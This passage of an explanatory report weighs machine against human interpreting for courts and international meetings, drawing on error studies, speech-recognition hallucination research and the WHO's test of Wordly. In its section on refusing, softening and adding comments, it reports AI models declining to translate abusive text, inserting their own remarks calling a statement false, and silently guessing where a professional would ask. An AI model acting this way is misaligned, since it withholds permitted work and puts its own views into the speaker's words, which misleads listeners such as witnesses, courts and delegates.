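| | Text 1 (speech) | Text 2 (speech) | Text 3 (interview) | Text 4 (interview) |
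|---|---|---|---|---|
| System B | 7.0 (22) | 7.0 (21) | 14.4 (3) | 17.4 (6) |
| System E | 8.8 (19) | 10.8 (16) | 15.6 (2) | 14.4 (10) |
| System C | 10.4 (18) | 15.8 (9) | 15.0 (2) | 18.2 (4) |
| System D | 26.2 (0) | 28.0 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 23.4 (0) |
| System A | 29.8 (0) | 34.8 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 22.4 (0) |
| Professionals, average | 11.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Students, average | 19.3 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 15.7 |

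On the speech, System B beat most of the human interpreters, including 10 of the 14 professionals on Text 1 and 9 on Text 2. On each interview text it beat only one professional. The professionals did slightly better on the interview than on the speech, while System B's score, where higher is worse, at least doubled. A speech read from a script tends to contain more information per minute, which is hard on human memory. An interview is less structured, but the listener has to work out what the speaker means, and the systems were much worse at that.

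The choice of product mattered as much as the type of speech. Systems A and D did worse than every human interpreter on all four texts, and they were also publicly available commercial products. A court that read only that "machines match professionals on prepared speech" could easily buy one of these weaker systems.

### Machines distort and people omit

The totals on the speech were similar, but the errors were very different. One interpreter scored 7.6 on Text 2, close to System B's 7.0. The interpreter made no major errors of meaning but left out the key message of three segments and many smaller details. System B kept nearly everything but got some of it wrong.

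The next table compares System B with the eight best human renditions of Text 2, and all five systems with all 26 people on Text 3. The figures are averages per rendition, except in the System B column. "Distortion" covers what Ding calls errors of meaning or logic.

| Type of error | Speech: System B | Speech: eight best people | Interview: five systems | Interview: 26 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
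| Major distortion | 4 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 4.0 |
| Minor shift in meaning | 9 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Major omission | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Minor omission | 0 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| Missing list items | 0 | 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |

When Sunak listed the growth AI would catalyse, the jobs it would create and the change it could deliver, human interpreters often dropped at least one of the three, while the strongest systems generally kept them all. Earlier research that Ding cites traces such omissions to the limits of working memory, which machines do not share. Skilled interpreters manage those limits by choosing what to leave out. On Text 2, the eight best interpreters averaged 1.5 major omissions each, and the eight worst averaged 9.0. Leaving out the right things is therefore a skill of good interpreters, and whoever is available on the day may not have it.

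Human interpreters also made major distortions, averaging about four per rendition of Text 3, an extract of roughly seven minutes. That is about a third of the machines' average, but still enough to concern a witness.

### Where the machine errors begin

After the blind scoring, the raters checked each major machine error against the English transcript that the system had displayed. If the Chinese followed a mistake already in the English, they attributed the error to speech recognition. On the speech, they attributed between 62.5% and 87.9% of each system's major errors to recognition, including four of System B's five. On Text 3, the share varied more between systems. It was 94.4% for System D and 83.3% for System A, but only 27.3% for System C and 18.2% (two of 11 errors) for System B.

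These shares are estimates, because a system need not translate from the transcript it displays. If they are roughly right, better microphones and better recognition would help the weak systems a great deal and the best ones much less in unscripted talk. Checking the source-language transcript would also be of limited use to a court, since most of System B's major errors on Text 3 arose where the displayed English had no visible problem.

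Amodei said in the interview that AI models were becoming more capable every few months and "that march has just been constant". Four of the five systems interpreted "march" as the month, but none of the 26 people did. People who mishear or misread a word usually have some idea of what the speaker could plausibly mean, so they discard readings that make no sense.

System E had no such check when it misheard "engineering leads", meaning senior engineers, as "engineering leaks". Its Chinese output described a leak of engineering information inside Anthropic and included a question about who was responsible, neither of which was in the interview. In a fraud trial, a similar error could attribute to a witness an allegation they never made.

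Systems also failed to separate speakers. When Amodei said "thank you for having me" and the interviewer replied "Not at all", System B merged the two turns into Chinese that thanked someone for not having the speaker attend in person. None of the five systems marked changes of speaker in its output. This is a serious weakness in cross-examination, where a short "no" may come from the witness or the lawyer and can't be understood without the question before it.

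Some machine errors are obvious to any listener, as when System D rendered a sentence about Google's Sycamore quantum computer as a remark about Google becoming a towering tree. The better systems produced more natural Chinese, so their errors were harder to spot. Ding suggests that the risk to listeners may be greatest with the highest-scoring systems, but presents this as an inference because the study did not test what real listeners understood.

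### Do other comparisons agree?

Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026) also used real speech systems in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*. In June 2025 they staged a live event at the University of Warsaw with a Polish introduction, a 40-minute lecture in English and questions in Polish. Two interpreters accredited by the European Union, two final-year students and two commercial systems all interpreted it at the same time. In samples totalling about 2,070 source words, the accredited pair made 11 errors, the student pair made 27, and the two systems made 53 and 51. The count gives every error the same weight, but some were very bad. When the lecturer described a Japanese woman who kills herself after losing her child, one system changed her into a man halfway through the sentence.

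The study shows that machine interpreters can omit what a speaker says. The lecturer began a quotation with "America is...", apologised for the slip and started again with "The Pacific is our ocean." One system reduced the whole sentence to the Polish word for "one". The other told listeners that America was sorry, an error that would be consequential in a diplomatic meeting.

A third comparison appears to favour the machine. *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* (Ioannidis, 2026) compares the official Greek interpretation of about 17 minutes of English speeches in the European Parliament with the output of DeepL's text translator, which worked from uncorrected speech-recognition transcripts. DeepL didn't have to keep up with a speaker and could read a whole sentence before translating it, so the study tests the translation step of a cascade under favourable conditions.

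Ioannidis counted 49 errors in the human output and 28 in DeepL's. Omissions made up 31 of the human errors and none of DeepL's. Without them, the human total falls to 18, fewer than DeepL's 28. The human output had four major errors, which mostly lost information, while DeepL's had three, which affected the names of institutions and the speaker's stance.

In one case, an error in the transcript led DeepL to translate the Court of Justice of the European Union as a "General Audit Office". More often the transcript was correct but the translation was too mild. The speaker said that the European Commission "failed to" take decisive action, which DeepL rendered in Greek as simply not taking it. DeepL also changed a "dizzying array" of violations to a series of violations. Both translations kept the facts but weakened the criticism of the Commission.

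The human output, by contrast, sharpened a speaker's implied criticism of the absent Council. The speaker thanked the Commission for being present, and the Greek version thanked it for being there "at least". Ioannidis treats this as good interpreting, and it may well have matched what the speaker meant, but under the strict court codes "at least" is an addition. The scoring rule counted such changes as strategy rather than error, which helps explain why the human output has no errors of pragmatic appropriateness and DeepL's has 11.

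Pan and Seeber (2026) compared four machine systems with professional interpreters in five target languages, according to Ding. They used re-enacted conference scenes and scored the machine output automatically, without expert ratings. The systems covered more of the source segments than the professionals did, though the measure can count skilful compression as omission. This result fits the other studies on completeness but provides little evidence about distortion.

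In an older study that Ding also discusses, Fantinuoli and Prandi (2021) found machines and people nearly equal in how much information they conveyed, even though four of the five speeches were impromptu. The study used only five two-minute extracts, each with a different interpreter, so its conflict with the Amodei interview result may mean little. Still, it is a reason not to treat the collapse on that interview as a general rule.

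### How far can a court rely on the contrast?

The pattern of machines distorting content and humans omitting it appears in both Ding and Ioannidis, which used different languages, scoring methods and kinds of system, so it is probably real for the products of that period. Its implications for risk are less certain.

Ding argues that an omission leaves the listener with less information, whereas a distortion leaves the listener with wrong information and no warning. This is often true of a conference speech, where a missing example does little harm, but much less often of testimony. If a witness says "he hit me, but not that night" and the interpreter omits the last four words, the judge also gets wrong information and no warning. Ding recognises this in the scoring guide, which classes the loss of a key qualifier as a major omission when the result misleads. Because a simultaneous interpreter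 talks over the speaker, a listener is unlikely to notice from the length that something is missing.

The weighting of errors also affects the rankings. Counting one major error as five minor ones was based on informal consultation with ten interpreters, although a large study of machine translation had arrived at the same ratio. Ding reran the rankings with other weights. If only major errors count, System B beats 15 people on Text 2 instead of 21, because many of the human errors were small omissions that are now ignored. If a major error counts as three minor ones, it beats 22. On Text 3 it beats three people under every weighting. The gap between speech and interview therefore remains, but a claim such as "better than 80% of interpreters" depends partly on how heavily missing details are penalized.

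The samples are small as well. Ding used one speaker for each type of speech, so differences attributed to preparation could instead come from Amodei's faster delivery or the presence of an interviewer. Each system was run only once. The raters knew some of the interpreters and could probably recognise the worst machine output, and the formal check on their agreement covered only five renditions. Ioannidis annotated everything alone. The Warsaw event had two accredited interpreters, and if they were exceptionally good, that would have widened the gap.

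All the products Ding tested also predate GPT-Live, DeepL's Aure models and Google's two Live Translate releases of 2026, so Ding's scores are a poor guide to the size of the gap in December 2026. The newer models may well have closed much of it on unscripted speech. But the companies' published averages don't separate distortions from omissions, so they don't show whether the balance between the two has changed.

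The three detailed studies covered English, Chinese, Polish and Greek, which all have plenty of text and recordings for systems to learn from. Ding's two speakers were native speakers with standard accents, and the sound went straight into the systems without a microphone in the room. Those conditions are very different from an echoing hearing room where a Mam speaker answers in her second language, so a court can learn almost nothing from the scores about how a system would handle her speech.

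### A good conference score can reward a breach

The studies also define errors differently from court rules. One speaker in the interview said, "You know, I think, I think, you know, we probably, probably agreed" with nearly all of something. System E carried the repetitions into Chinese. Ding cites this as an example of "disfluency carryover", which the scoring guide defines as unnecessarily keeping fillers, repetitions, false starts and hesitations that the interpreter should have filtered or smoothed. Ding's suggested improvement means roughly that we may all agree with most of it.

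That is a sensible rendition for a business audience. In court it would be smoothing, because it drops both instances of "I think" and makes a speaker who was searching for words sound composed. The fault falls under a separate assessment of the Chinese, not the error score explained above, but Ding reports it as one of the main weaknesses of machines in unscripted speech.

System E rendered the repeated "I think" with two different Chinese verbs, roughly "I believe, I feel", so the speaker seems to search for the right word instead of repeating one. It also changed agreeing with most of something into reaching a broad consensus. A court needs both the hesitation and the meaning, and System E preserved neither quite faithfully. These errors are reason not to conclude that it was the better court interpreter.

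System D was the only one of the five whose output did not show the same rise in carried-over hesitations on the interview, which Ding takes as a hint that developers can already suppress them. That would be progress for conference users, but a court that chose a system for its clean transcripts would lose evidence of doubt. System D was also one of the two worst at conveying meaning.

Korybski and colleagues count the same habit as a strength in human interpreters. They use the term "effective editions" for places where an interpreter improves on the speaker, for example by waiting out a false start and delivering only the finished sentence. The human interpreters did this ten times as often as the machines. The accredited interpreters turned the stumble about America and the Pacific into a clean quotation. An interpreter who did that to the witness in the corridor would hide that she had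 first said "pushed".

A person or a machine can therefore get a low error score and still make the changes that legal codes forbid. To score a rendition for court, raters would have to count a dropped hedge or a repaired false start as lost content, and mark down an added "therefore" or "at least". They would also need recordings of frightened or evasive people answering short questions, with consecutive interpreting in both directions. All four of the 2026 comparisons used simultaneous interpreting, or a text stand-in for it, on lectures, speeches, interviews and conference scenes.

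## How does a model change meaning without anyone noticing?

Many unnoticed changes in meaning come from the way these models produce language. A speech recogniser or translation model builds its output piece by piece, calculating how probable each possible next piece is from the input (the audio or the source text) and the patterns of ordinary language it learned in training. With a clear recording of a common sentence, the input and the learned patterns agree. When the audio is faint, or the speaker says something unusual or ambiguous, the patterns count for more and the output moves towards what people usually say. The patterns also keep the output fluent. General-purpose models can change meaning further because their developers also train them to avoid harmful content.

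### A likely word in place of the true one

Suppose a Nigerian woman gives her account in English to an Italian asylum officer and says, "My uncle sold me." The speech recogniser outputs "My uncle told me", a far more common phrase, and the translation model turns it into fluent Italian. The officer asks what her uncle told her, unaware that she has just described being trafficked.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, gives a milder example. A speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter." The transcript changed peanut butter to butter and sounds like a recipe.

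Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, measured how far six speech models depend on the sound of a particular word. They used recordings of talks, meetings and audiobooks. In each utterance they replaced one word or short phrase with silence, then compared the probability that the model gave the correct word before and after:

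contribution of the sound = probability with the original audio ÷ probability with the word silenced

If a model gives "arm" a probability of 0.90 with the original audio and 0.60 with the gap, the ratio is 1.5, so the model could nearly do without the sound. If the probability falls to 0.03, the ratio is 30. The researchers treated any ratio up to 2 as weak dependence. (Where a model splits a word into several pieces, they averaged the ratios.)

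Across the models, 33% to 49% of the single words they transcribed correctly depended only weakly on their own sound. When silence replaced these words and similarly weakly dependent phrases in the recordings, the models still wrote them in 69% to 96% of cases.

Relying on expectation is often useful, since a cough or a slammed door can cover a word that anyone could guess. The figures describe correct words, so they are not error rates. The experiment also removed the sound of a word without substituting a different one, whereas a clearly spoken "sold" gives the model some evidence against "told". Still, the experiment shows how much of a correct transcript can rest on expectation, which is least reliable when a witness describes an unusual event.

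A model with a good accuracy score can still change meaning without anyone noticing. The usual measure, word error rate, counts wrong, missing and added words against a correct transcript. Sailor and colleagues found practically no association between that rate and how much a model's output depended on the sound. Of the six models, Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average error rate, at 5.2%, but also one of the two highest shares of words that depended only weakly on the sound, at about 44%.

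### Text invented over silence

In one run, Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and in another, one about dipping sticks in egg wash. Researchers call such text, which has no basis in the audio, a hallucination.

In the spring of 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short segments of English interviews through Whisper. The 437 speakers included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because invented text tends to change between runs, the researchers processed the recordings twice and looked for segments where the transcripts differed and contained more than the speaker had said. They checked these segments by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187, or 1.4% of the total.

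The researchers classed 38% of the hallucinations as harmful because they introduced violence, false personal details or a false air of authority. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Another speaker mentioned being cared for by three men, and Whisper added names for the men and a claim that the speaker could "command the inmates". Hallucinations were more common in recordings with longer stretches without speech, which are typical of people with aphasia. Frightened witnesses also pause, but the study did not test any.

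Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that Whisper can't output silence as such, so it has to stop generating text instead, and its training included very few examples of that. When the audio contains hardly any evidence of speech, the patterns Whisper learned in training mostly determine the output.

Zolkepli's tests show that the original weakness remains in Whisper large-v3, which users still download about 4.6 million times a month. It wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips and 97% of 600 music clips. These rates are far higher than 1.4% because the tests used only clips for which the model should have written nothing. Newer recognisers from other developers have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, four of them wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for the study's own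 model.

Researchers have become much better at reducing invented text since 2024. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted Whisper's internal calculations while it ran, which cut its hallucination rate on non-speech audio from about 87% to 27% with little loss of accuracy on speech. Another approach is to train the model on noise and music for which the correct transcript is empty, but this can go wrong, as Zolkepli's comparison shows:

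| Version of Whisper | Silent clips with invented words | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| Malay version trained partly on non-speech audio | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 82.7% |

The last column covers synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching". The Malay version invented less but also discarded a great deal of real speech. It wrote nothing for 58% of the clips in which a word or other unit was repeated. Those clips were artificial, but a system that treats repetition as noise could also omit a witness's "no, no, no". Zolkepli's version did better because its training included empty clips and recordings in which a voice actually says the suspect phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of a separate set of real recordings without voices.

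Recognisers also invent text when somebody is speaking. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and marked every passage in seven recognisers' transcripts that matched nothing in the audio. Depending on the system, 21% to 44% of transcripts contained invented text. The researchers chose clips on which the systems disagreed, so those percentages don't measure how often recognisers invent text in ordinary use. Much of the invented text was short and commonplace. All seven systems invented "yeah", "okay" and "but", and six invented "yes".

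An invented "yes" that would only clutter the transcript of an earnings call may be taken as an admission in a cross-examination, and a translation model will translate it perfectly. Blocking a list of phrases that models are known to invent would be dangerous in court, because witnesses do say yes and the filter could delete a real answer.

Recording quality seems to matter a great deal. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for runaway repetition and for words transcribed where a speech detector found no speech. Four of the parliamentary clips had these problems, compared with 235 of the clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones. A delegate speaking into a good microphone therefore runs much less risk than an applicant recorded by a phone across the table.

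### Filling in what the speaker left open

Meaning can change even when the transcript is perfect. The Quechua pronoun "pay" can mean "he" or "she", so if an applicant says that "pay" came to the house at night, an English translation normally needs a gendered pronoun. Spanish sentences without a subject, such as the witness's "me tocó el brazo", create the same problem. A human interpreter can look back at what the applicant said earlier, or ask. A translation model can also use the context if the system supplies it. Otherwise, it tends to output whichever pronoun is more common in similar sentences, which is probably "he" for a night-time visitor in an account of violence. The officer then records the attacker as male, and the applicant may later have to explain why her story appears to have changed.

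In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) tested how language models handle a request they can't carry out without guessing. They asked eight models to translate an English recipe into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", and wrote each request in one of 17 languages. A model asked in Ukrainian to translate into the enemy's language therefore had to work out who Ukraine's enemy was, or ask. The recipes were for national dishes, such as borscht, or for plain pancakes.

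The models usually guessed the target language. All eight took requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani to mean Russian, requests in Hebrew to mean Arabic, and requests in Thai to mean Lao. Apart from English, Russian was the most frequent target for almost every model and wording. It was even more dominant when the topic was pancakes than when it was national dishes. The one word describing the other country also affected which language the models chose.

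GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification most often and translated less than most of the models. When they gave a reason, it was usually vague. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, also American, guessed about as widely as the four Chinese models. Mistral Large, from France, often cited a war or occupation to justify its choice, but it almost never translated when the word was "coloniser". The models rarely refused outright.

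The abstract says the Chinese models chose silently, but the detailed results clearly support this only for Qwen 3.7 Plus, which explained its choices least of the eight models. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5 were among the models that explained their choices most, usually by citing a conflict. Users of these three would at least have seen that the model had made a political assumption. Live interpreting seldom leaves room for such a note, and a system that produces only the translation would hide the assumption completely.

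The task is very artificial. Nobody at a hearing asks for a translation into the enemy's language, and the ambiguity was in the instruction rather than in a speaker's words. The 15,680 responses are ten repeats of 1,568 combinations of model and request, at a setting meant to make the output as repeatable as possible, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the responses into categories, and Gorovaia and colleagues report descriptive patterns without statistical tests. Still, the study is good evidence that models often resolve an ambiguity themselves when a professional interpreter would have to raise it.

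### Tidying away doubt

Hedges and self-corrections are easy to lose because a sentence usually works without them. "I think he pushed me" still makes sense when shortened to "He pushed me". Some languages mark doubt in the grammar, where it is even easier to miss. In Cuzco Quechua, a speaker can add the ending "-si" to show that she is repeating what others told her. An English version that gives only the event turns hearsay into an eyewitness account, and English listeners will not notice that the ending is missing.

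Developers have little reason to make recognisers preserve hesitation, because of how they score them. Word error rate counts a lost "not" and a lost "the" as one error each. Many evaluations don't count fillers at all. The scoring software that OpenAI released with Whisper removes "um", "uh" and "mhm" from English transcripts before comparing them, so a recogniser can drop a witness's "mhm" without penalty even when it was her whole answer. Sailor and colleagues also left spoken fillers out of the words they tested.

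The studies in the previous section suggest that machines smooth speech less than people do, but they cover lectures and interviews, in which interpreters are supposed to edit. They don't show how often a machine would drop a frightened witness's hedges, polite forms or anger. Smoothing may increase as products improve, since a language model can repair a false start far more elegantly than older translation software could.

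### Refusing, softening and adding comments

Critics often say that AI models sanitise speech. This criticism covers several behaviours, and the evidence is strongest for refusal. Developers train general-purpose models to decline some harmful requests, and a model may treat a request to translate a threat or a description of rape as harmful.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested whether translation into English helps software find abusive posts in 17 languages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, declined to translate some of the abuse. The researchers then trained the model further on translation examples, and refusals fell in every language. When annotators checked a sample of the posts behind the apparent refusals, they found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

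The refusal rates are less reliable than that contrast. Software counted the refusals, and when annotators checked the outputs it had flagged in Levantine Arabic, only 40% were real refusals. Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the result suggests that refusal depends heavily on how developers train a model and isn't inherent to translating with one.

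A model's refusal is easy to notice on a screen but may be missed in a live voice system. If an officer asks an applicant what the soldiers did to her and the synthetic voice replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", he could reasonably think she has declined to answer. Interpreters speak in the first person as the speaker, and when a voice system does the same, listeners can't tell whether "I" means the speaker or the system.

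Softening is harder to detect because the model still produces a translation. "He raped me" might become "he hurt me", or an insult might become a complaint. *Translate, then Detect* offers some indirect evidence against wholesale softening. In 13 of the 16 languages with a suitable comparison, the best combination of translator and English abuse detector outperformed the best detector that worked on the original language without training on similar data. That would be unlikely if translation routinely removed the abuse. But the researchers scored how well each method ranked abusive posts above harmless ones, and a slur translated as a milder insult could still rank above a harmless post. The translations could therefore have softened a good deal of the abuse.

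*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's translation system for 1,600 languages, reports that the systems tested reliably preserve the toxicity of the source text. The test compared the toxicity scores of each source sentence and its translation, after correcting for the scoring software's bias towards particular languages. It flagged a translation if the score rose by more than a set threshold and the result looked at least somewhat toxic. Across 207 languages, it flagged no more than 1.1% of any system's translations.

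However, all the source sentences were harmless. The test therefore shows that these systems seldom add insults, but it can't show whether they preserve insults that a speaker makes. The two Meta studies don't conflict, since one found that a chat model sometimes refuses to translate abuse and the other found that translation systems rarely add it.

Translations can become milder without any safety training. In the European Parliament speeches discussed earlier, DeepL's translator weakened "failed to" and "dizzying array", neither of which is offensive. Replacing a striking phrase with a more common one may be enough to soften a criticism. If so, removing a model's safety restrictions would stop refusals but leave much of the softening.

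Some models also add their own comments to a translation. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, describes this in *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode Values*. It illustrates the problem with a Russian government statement about removing Nazis from Ukraine, to which the model adds a sentence calling the claim false. The addition may be accurate, but nothing separates it from the statement, so the Russian government appears to contradict itself. In a companion post, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, GDELT also reports models refusing to translate news articles that conflict with their built-in values. These are a practitioner's observations and can't be used to estimate how common either behaviour is.

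The evidence only partly supports the claim that models sanitise speech. Some models have refused to translate offensive text, and some translations are too mild, but there is little evidence that models consistently soften threats or accounts of sexual violence. Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues write in *ETHICA-MT*, a framework for studying ethical choices in machine translation, that researchers had not systematically examined language models' default ethical tendencies as translators.

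### Political wording

In political speech, a synonym can change which side a speaker seems to be on. An Israeli minister who says "Judea and Samaria" uses a name that implies a historical claim to the land. If a model translates this as "the West Bank", it identifies the same territory in words many English listeners would find more neutral, but it removes the claim. Other delegates then can't object to the claim, and the minister's supporters may think he has made a concession.

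In *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation of Controversial Texts* (2026), Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky studied how three models translate politically sensitive texts between Hebrew and English, including terms such as "terrorist" and "militant". ChatGPT-4 moved texts to the left when translating into English and to the right when translating into Hebrew. In a negotiation, that would make each side sound somewhat more agreeable to the other than it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the source. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking has little value now, but the differences between the three suggest that such slanting is not inevitable.

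A speaker's politics might also affect the overall quality of a translation. *On the Political Fairness of Multilingual Large Language Models* compared translations of speeches from several political parties. The quality of a finished model's translations correlated with perplexity, which measures how surprising the text was to the model before developers trained it for conversation. A party that uses unusual language could therefore get worse translations than one that uses familiar phrases, even if nobody intended this.

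In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Two conversations, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian, began with a request to translate the statement, but the published comparison concerns the political analysis that followed. The study therefore did not measure bias in translation, although Gorovaia and colleagues cite it as if it had.

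The two analyses agreed on most of the facts but differed sharply in their judgements. The model described the signatories in Russian as a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", and in Ukrainian as a professional civic elite that restrained those in power from below. Smirnov acknowledges that some of this difference could be chance, since there was only one conversation in each language.

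*Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested openly available models on narratives about Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The models differed more from each other in Russian, where a model adapted for Ukrainian gave less support than average to the factual, Ukrainian position and a Russian model gave more. This is a reason not to assume that a model simply adopts the politics of the language it is using.

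Both studies concern what a model writes when someone asks for its assessment. A delegation that uses a general-purpose model only to translate may never encounter the problem. But the same model will also summarise a speech or explain what the speaker meant, and delegates who rely on its explanation could get different accounts of the same speech if they ask in different languages.

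## What has gone wrong in diplomatic and international meetings?

Delegates at international meetings speak for states. Mistranslating a minister can therefore attribute to a government a position it never took, and listeners may respond before anyone finds the error. Diplomatic speech is also hard to translate safely, because some of its vagueness is deliberate and a single place name can imply a claim to territory.

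### Ambiguity on purpose

Negotiators who cannot settle a point sometimes choose wording that each side can read in its own way. The best-known case is Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel has long argued that the missing "the" lets it keep some of the land, while Arab governments read the sentence as requiring a full withdrawal. The French text has "des territoires occupés", which most naturally means "from the occupied territories". French has no equally natural way to leave the question open.

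Abdellaoui (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence at UN*, lists preserving negotiated ambiguity among the skills UN translators have built up over decades. She revises translations at the UN in Geneva and represents staff there, so she has an interest in the matter, but the skill is real. A model could easily settle on one reading of a deliberately ambiguous phrase, just as it may guess a gender for a Quechua pronoun.

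Asking the speaker to clarify, as a court interpreter would, does not work here because the delegates may have spent a week making the phrase unclear, and a public answer could undo the agreement. The interpreter has to find wording in the target language that is just as ambiguous. None of the comparisons between machines and people described earlier tested whether a machine can do this.

### Two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

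Human translators have also changed the meaning of agreements, once with effects that have lasted almost two centuries. On 6 February 1840, Māori chiefs and William Hobson, who represented the British Crown, signed a treaty at Waitangi in New Zealand. Henry Williams, a missionary, and his son Edward had translated the English draft into Māori overnight. More than 500 chiefs signed over the following months, nearly all of them on the Māori text and only 39 on the English one.

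| | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs gave the Crown (article 1) | "Sovereignty" | "Kawanatanga", or governance, a word formed from "kawana" (governor) |
| What the chiefs kept (article 2) | Possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other properties | "Tino rangatiratanga", or full chieftainship, over their lands, villages and everything they treasured |

A chief who read the Māori text could reasonably think he was accepting a governor, perhaps to control the settlers, while keeping authority over his own people, but a British official who read the English text saw a transfer of sovereignty. Williams had stronger words available, since he had also translated a declaration of independence that chiefs signed in 1835, which used "kingitanga" (kingship) and "mana" (authority) for sovereign power. Historians still disagree about whether he avoided those words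 to get the treaty signed or ran short of time.

The Crown acted on the English version, and Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country in May 1840. War followed in the 1840s and again in the 1860s, when the government confiscated large areas of Māori land. The translation left each side with a text that supported its own view, though it did not cause all of the conflict, since settlers wanted the land regardless of the treaty. In 1877 a New Zealand judge dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity". Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear Māori claims and told it to consider both texts. In 2014 the tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. The government replied that the Crown still holds it.

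Neither text is garbled, so the difference is a silent meaning shift of the most serious kind. Scholars could find it because both texts survive on paper. When a machine interprets at a meeting, there may be nothing to compare unless somebody records both the speaker and the machine's output.

### The WHO's test of Wordly

The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* describes an unusually detailed test of machine interpreting, including the method and every score. WHO departments had asked whether AI could keep meetings multilingual when money was short, so the organization's interpreters tested Wordly, a commercial system that outside consultants rated as the leading provider.

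The team took 18 speeches from the World Health Assembly of May 2024, three each in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Wordly interpreted each speech into the other five languages, which gave 90 renditions. For 12 of the speeches, the testers told the system which language to expect. The other six ran as one multilingual sequence, and Wordly had to detect each language itself.

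Graders divided the renditions into segments of one or two sentences and gave each segment 1 point (good), 0.5 (poor) or 0 (unacceptable). They graded content, and took style and voice into account only where these affected the meaning. The score is the share of possible points:

score = points awarded ÷ number of segments

A rendition with four good segments, three poor ones and three unacceptable ones would score 55%, below the pass mark of 75%. Graders also counted "reputational risks", meaning passages that could expose a speaker to ridicule, damage the image of the WHO or a country, cause diplomatic trouble or disrupt the meeting.

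Only one of the 90 renditions passed, the French rendition of Australia's speech, which scored 83%. The average was 46%, and the lowest score was 5%, for the Arabic rendition of a speech by the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Every rendition contained at least one reputational risk, for a total of 228. The WHO had decided in advance that a single risk would disqualify a rendition, so by that rule the rendition of Australia's speech failed too. Renditions into English had the highest average score (51%) but also the most risks (46), which suggests that a better score did not make a rendition safer.

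Some errors would have been very hard to notice. An Arabic speaker said that maternal mortality had fallen by about 70%, but in the French and Russian renditions it had fallen to about 70%. That meant roughly seven deaths remained for every ten before, instead of three, and both figures are believable in a health speech.

Spain's delegate said that Hamas had committed terrorist attacks. The Arabic voice replaced "Hamas" with "Ifer", which means nothing, while Wordly's written transcript replaced it with the United States. Listeners would have known that something was wrong, but readers of the transcript would have seen Spain accuse an ally of terrorism. Bangladesh's delegate ended with "Joy Bangla", a national slogan. Wordly treated it as the name of the man chairing the meeting, and used feminine forms for him in languages that mark gender. A human interpreter who did not know the phrase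 could have repeated it or left it out.

Delays also caused omissions. Wordly sometimes started interpreting more than 32 seconds after the speaker, and it sometimes left out the last sentences of a speech.

### How much does the WHO result prove?

The team used speeches that delegates had really given, selecting them for strong accents, figures, acronyms, cultural references and complicated grammar, and classed half of them as very fast. A few very hard speeches do not explain the low scores, because the average rises only to about 50% without the three lowest-scoring ones (from Uzbekistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Senegal). Speed does not explain the scores either. Spain's delegate was the fastest speaker, at 185 words a minute, and the renditions of that speech averaged 65%, among the best in the test.

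A more serious weakness is that nobody scored human interpreters on the same scale. The WHO adapted its criteria from the UN's examination for interpreters, but working conditions at the Assembly differ from those in an examination, and interpreters leave out a good deal when a speaker reads at 185 words a minute. Some professional renditions might also have scored below 75%. The Assembly's own interpreters had interpreted these speeches, so a comparison was probably feasible. The test shows that Wordly often failed to convey what delegates said, but not how much worse it was than a human interpreter.

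The graders were WHO interpreters and translators, with help from one current and one former interpreting teacher at the University of Geneva. They knew they were grading a machine, and Wordly would replace some of their colleagues. The WHO does not report that a second grader checked the scores. "Reputational risk" is also such a broad category that a suspicious grader could find one almost anywhere, so the count of 228 is only a rough measure. These problems do not affect individual examples such as "to 70%", which is wrong regardless of who grades it.

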